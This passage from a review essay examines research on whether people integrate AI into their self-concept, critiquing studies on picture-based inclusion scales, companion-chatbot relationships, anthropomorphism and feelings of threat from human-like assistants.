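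He and colleagues also see an advantage in the four pictures together correlating more strongly with AI identity, attachment and dependence than the overlap picture alone. Among students, the overlap picture explained 20.2% of the variation in AI identity, and all four explained 36.5%. Some of this gain could come from the extra questions, which usually make a scale less noisy. But the distance and size pictures may also measure closeness and importance, which questionnaires about attachment and identity already cover. If the scale is supposed to measure something different, a stronger correlation with those questionnaires is not clearly an improvement.

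The scores are hard to read as measures of how far people have taken AI into the self. On the overlap picture, which runs from 1 to 7, students averaged 4.80 and employees 4.88. British and American adults who used AI for company, in a study described below, averaged only 3.46 on a similar set of circles. Ordinary students seem unlikely to have taken AI further into the self than people with AI companions. Culture may affect how people read the pictures, and He and colleagues asked about AI in general while the other study asked about one companion. The scale may be good for comparing people within a sample, but a score of 5 does not mean that someone has merged with an AI.

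### Does inclusion make AI less threatening?

In their third study, He and colleagues asked whether people who include AI in the self feel less threatened by it. A group of 240 students and employees completed the picture scale and the AI identity questionnaire. About 15 days later, they answered four questions about feeling threatened by AI, such as whether they worried that it would replace their job one day.

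People with higher picture scores worried less (a correlation of −0.36, or about 13% shared variation). A stronger AI identity also went with less worry, but only among roughly the half of participants with the highest picture scores. Most of the others showed no clear relationship, and for about 13 people with very low scores, a stronger AI identity went with more worry. He and colleagues suggest that people who have taken AI into the self experience its growing abilities as an extension of their own. For example, a translator who thinks of the software's fluency as partly hers may welcome a better version instead of dreading it as a competitor.

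The correlation would look the same if the influence ran the other way. People with secure jobs have less reason to keep AI at a distance, so a lack of worry could lead them to include AI in their self-concept. The 15-day gap does not settle the order, because the researchers did not measure worry at the start. Most people's job worries probably change little in two weeks, so the later answers may largely reflect those participants already had when they chose their circles. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show a change in threat.

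Skill with AI could also make people both feel closer to it and worry less about their jobs. The researchers adjusted for how long people used AI each day, but not for how well they used it.

The finding about AI identity needs particular caution because picture scores and AI identity were correlated (0.58). When two predictors overlap this much, a curved relationship between one predictor and the outcome can look like a combined effect of both. If worry falls slowly at low picture scores and steeply at high ones, AI identity could seem to matter only for people with high scores even if it had no influence.

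### Three routes into the self

In the model that He and colleagues build on, Campbell, Ellison and Ross (2025) propose three routes by which AI can extend the self. It can add to people's abilities, become a partner, or change how people understand themselves. Only the partner route needs anthropomorphism.

The ability route is the easiest to accept, since people have always relied on tools. He and colleagues connect it with the *extended mind*, an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it as others rely on memory. But relying on something to think does not make it part of the self-concept. Someone who uses a calculator for every sum can still think of themselves as bad at arithmetic. Integration would require them to think of the calculator's ability as partly their own.

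The partner route is self-expansion with an AI instead of a spouse. A user comes to see Nora as someone, values Nora's company and gradually adopts some of Nora's views, including those about the user.

*The Intercepted Self* (2025) starts from the idea that the self is a process rather than a fixed core, and that people become who they are through their dealings with others and the world. An AI that takes part in those dealings could affect how people relate to themselves. For example, a user may set out to write an angry letter, accept the AI's suggestion of a forgiving one, and conclude that they are a forgiving person.

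*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* makes a related argument about *practical identity*, the roles and commitments through which people understand themselves and decide what to do. People who think of themselves as Nora's partner may feel they ought to be home in time to talk. The argument applies whether or not a relationship with an AI is real, because people can organise their lives around the role either way. The effect should also vary with the role, since being a pupil makes different demands from being a partner.

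### Influence without inclusion

Much of the evidence that AI can influence how people see themselves concerns effects other than taking an AI into the self-concept. *AI-Mediated Self* reviews 102 human–computer interaction papers published between 2013 and July 2025 and describes several examples. In one study, American teenagers who used language models for their college application essays wrote less personally meaningful essays. They still thought the AI's essays were better, and some lost confidence in their own abilities. In another, children became distressed when AI-generated portraits got their age or gender wrong, and some blamed themselves.

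These are effects on the self-concept, but neither group necessarily took the AI into it. A teenager could come to believe a tidy story about overcoming adversity, forget which program wrote it, and still choose two completely separate circles on the scale by He and colleagues. People who describe themselves slightly differently after one chat with an AI may not see it as part of themselves either. Similarly, a teacher can change how pupils see themselves without any of them thinking the teacher is part of who they are.

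The review sorts the ways in which researchers relate AI to the self into four kinds. Many papers fall into more than one.

| Relation of AI to the self | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative partner | 88 | a poet reworks lines that a language model suggested |
| Bounded tool | 69 | a program shows users where they overestimate their own ability |
| Intimate mirror | 54 | a system turns journal entries into music that reflects the writer's feelings |
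| Representative | 24 | an "AI afterlife" agent speaks for someone who has died |

These counts show what researchers chose to study, not how people usually use AI. One person did most of the sorting, and the researchers did not measure agreement between independent readers. Papers on partners outnumber papers on tools, but in *Servant by default?* (2023), 729 frequent users of conversational AI described their relationship with it more as that of master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. That survey predates most people's experience with fluent chatbots, so the balance may have shifted since.

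The review also shows why researchers should measure how users experience an AI rather than infer it from the design. In one study, people experienced letters from an AI version of their future self as coming from themselves, but often saw chat-based agents with a similar purpose as friends or counsellors. Letters might therefore work better than chat-based agents for helping people identify with their future selves.

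The three routes may not be distinct, or the pictures may not measure them separately. He and colleagues link overlap mainly to ability, distance to partnership and centrality to self-understanding, so someone who values an AI only for the skills it adds should score high on overlap and low on closeness. But overlap and closeness had the strongest correlation of any two pictures in both samples (0.63 and 0.66).

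He and colleagues propose that this happens because the routes reinforce one another. *The Digital Centaur as a Type of Technologically Augmented Human* provides some support, citing a longitudinal study in which practical and social uses of technology reinforced each other over time. People who find an AI useful may spend more time with it and grow fond of it. But the pictures would also correlate if respondents took all four as measures of how much AI matters to them. Either way, a total score on the scale cannot show which route a person took.

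### Four relationships with an AI

In their 2022 framework, Alabed and colleagues also propose that perceiving a match with an AI leads users to integrate it into their self-concept. Alabed, Javornik and colleagues (2024) explored both ideas in *More than just a chat*, interviewing 20 regular users of conversational AI, including Siri, Google Assistant and Replika. The team described four types of relationship, which differ in how well the AI seems to match the user and how far the user has integrated it into the self-concept.

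In *committed* and *replacement* relationships, the match between user and AI was strong, as was the AI's integration into the user's self-concept. These users relied on an AI for companionship and for emotional tasks such as personal growth or overcoming past trauma. The researchers warn that these users may change what they expect from other people. Users in *aspiring* relationships also wanted company, because they felt lonely or excluded, but the AI's technical limits got in the way. Users in *functional* relationships saw the AI as important to how well they did their jobs, but felt it was unlike them. They kept separate from it, partly because they feared losing their uniqueness and autonomy.

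In the committed and replacement relationships, a strong match went with strong integration, which fits the framework. But the integration could easily have come first. Someone who has confided in a Replika for a year has had time to shape it to their own tastes, and people may see a likeness in anything they have come to regard as their own. The researchers also chose the two dimensions from their own framework, so it is unsurprising that they could sort users by them.

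Whether the functional users contradict the framework depends on what counts as part of the self. If doing a job well is part of who someone is, and an AI is part of how they do it, then these users have integrated an AI that they find quite unlike themselves, which would be a counterexample. But if integration requires people to feel that the AI itself is part of them, these users have not integrated it, and the framework correctly predicts that a poor match goes with low integration.

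The second interpretation seems closer to what these users said, since they deliberately distinguished themselves from the AI. Their accounts are good evidence that people can rely heavily on an AI without making it part of the self, but weaker evidence that people can make an AI part of the self when they see it as unlike them. To show that, researchers would need users who say something like "this is how I think now" about an AI that they consider nothing like them.

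Twenty interviews cannot show how common such relationships are, and the sample did not include ChatGPT users. People who used Siri for work may have found it easier to stay detached from it than people who draft every email with a fluent language model.

### Closeness without belief in a mind

*Self-Expansion Through AI* more directly challenges the first half of the framework, in which integration begins with seeing an AI as human-like. Ali Sahandi and Jaime Banks reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used text-based AI for social purposes. About three-quarters had a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, as their companion. The researchers used *latent profile analysis*, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on five groups.

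The table gives each group's average on scales from 1 to 7. "Usefulness" measures how much practical benefits motivated people to use the AI, and "feelings" measures how much they thought it could have experiences such as joy or fear.

| Group | Share of sample | Overlap of circles | Usefulness | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 4.56 | 1.13 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 5.40 | 1.69 |
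| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 5.21 | 3.43 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 6.23 | 3.36 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.95 | 3.94 |

Even the intimate-bonded group, whose circles overlapped most, scored just below the midpoint for attributing feelings to their AI. Intimate-casual users attributed no more feelings to their AI than neutral-utilitarian users did, but reported considerably more overlap.

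This is reasonable evidence for Sahandi and Banks's conclusion that a firm belief in the AI's feelings is unnecessary, but it is not evidence that anthropomorphism makes no difference. The group with the most overlap attributed the most feelings to the AI, and the group with no overlap attributed almost none. An average near the midpoint could also hide a split, with some of the roughly 30 intimate-bonded users convinced that their AI has feelings and others convinced that it does not. The questions also covered only one aspect of anthropomorphism. Someone who doubts that Nora feels joy may still think of Nora as witty, loyal and capable of making plans.

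Sahandi and Banks also point out that usefulness and closeness broadly rose together, so people did not seem to choose between a tool and a companion. This fits the idea that the routes reinforce one another. However, the intimate-bonded group averaged 6.95 out of 7 both on usefulness and on how enriching the relationship was, so nearly everyone in it chose the highest option nearly every time. Some people tend to agree strongly with whatever a questionnaire asks, and a group of them would produce similar scores.

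The groups may also be less distinct than their names suggest. A six-group model did better on one standard criterion, but the researchers kept five groups because adding a sixth split existing ones without revealing a distinct pattern. They describe the five as positions on a continuum, which seems more accurate than calling them five kinds of user.

The group a user belonged to explained 34% of the variation in how far the AI satisfied their need to feel close and cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Intimate-bonded users were the least lonely, though a single survey cannot show whether the AI helped or whether people with fuller social lives also find it easier to enjoy an AI's company.

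Sahandi and Banks's study and the main surveys of students and employees by He and colleagues are cross-sectional, meaning that each measured everything at one time. None of them randomly assigned how human-like the AI was or how well it matched the user, so they cannot show whether a match causes integration, as the second half of the framework claims. They can show that integration sometimes occurs without a firm belief in the AI's mind, which is enough to reject the claim that such a belief is necessary.

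An experiment could vary human-likeness and similarity separately. For several weeks, people would use an assistant that was either human-like or plain, with a working style either similar to theirs or different. The researchers could then adapt the 1991 reaction-time test to measure how long people hesitated over whether a trait described them. Hesitation over traits true of only the person or only the assistant would be better evidence of integration than a choice of circles, provided people had not hesitated over the same traits before the trial. If the plain assistant with a different style produced as much hesitation as the others, neither half of the framework would be needed to explain it.

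### When a human-like AI threatens identity

Human-like design might also hinder integration. People who value being human partly because it seems special may be uneasy about a machine that appears to have a mind. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a narrative review of the psychiatric literature, describes this as a distinct kind of anxiety, in which people become unsure where the boundary between humans and machines lies. The functional users who feared for their uniqueness seem to have had a mild form of this anxiety.

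In the doctoral thesis *The Rise of Intelligent Technologies and Social Media*, Uysal examined this threat among smart speaker owners. In the first of two studies, 238 people in the UK completed surveys six months apart. They rated how far their assistant had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. They also rated how threatening they found it, including whether it "makes me worry about my place in the world".

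People who attributed more of a mind to their assistant trusted it more (a correlation of 0.28) but also found it more threatening (0.27). In a second group of Amazon speaker owners, the correlation with threat was 0.44. Uysal compares this to a manager who values an excellent employee but fears that the employee will one day take their job.

People who felt threatened also tended to worry more about privacy, and people who worried about privacy had slightly lower well-being. Uysal had also predicted that anthropomorphism, by making people feel threatened, would reduce their satisfaction with the assistant and their well-being. The first study supported neither prediction, and the raw correlations between anthropomorphism and well-being were close to zero in both groups (0.06 and −0.01). Uysal nevertheless writes in the thesis's abstract that human-like assistants can "diminish overall well-being".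 The associations with privacy concern are not enough to show that a human-like assistant makes its owner unhappy.

The link between human-likeness and privacy concern was inconsistent. In the first study, people who found their assistant more human-like were no more worried about privacy overall (a correlation of −0.08). Uysal's analysis suggests that two tendencies cancelled out: people who felt more threatened tended to worry more, while those who trusted the assistant more tended to worry less. In the second group, the overall correlation was positive (0.20).

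The threat scale is also broader than its name. Its items cover people's place in the world, whether the assistant could damage relations between people, and whether someone could easily use it for evil. A person could agree with the last two without feeling that their own identity was at risk. Agreement might just reflect a general suspicion of technology, which would explain why threat and privacy concerns are correlated.

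The six-month gap makes it less likely that a passing mood affected both sets of answers, but it does not show what caused the threat, because Uysal measured how human-like people found their assistant and did not vary how human-like it was. The second study was a field experiment that randomly assigned people to receive information about privacy or encouragement to change their settings. It can show whether such measures help people feel more in control, but not whether human-like design makes an assistant threatening.

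According to Uysal, the link between anthropomorphism and threat was strongest among people who had owned their assistant for longer and scored higher on "closeness" to it. Closeness here measured how consequential people found tasks such as setting reminders, ordering products and controlling the lights, so the result doesn't show that people feel more threatened as they grow attached. Neither closeness nor length of ownership made a significant difference alone, and the combined result was only modestly significant, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

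Uysal's results can be reconciled with those of He and colleagues, who found less worry among people closer to AI. People who think of an AI's abilities as their own have nothing to compete with, while people who see a separate mind in it may see a rival. The studies also measured different worries, one about losing a job and the other about the value of human existence. If the first explanation is right, making an AI more human-like could help some users accept it as a partner but make others less willing to treat it as an extension of themselves.
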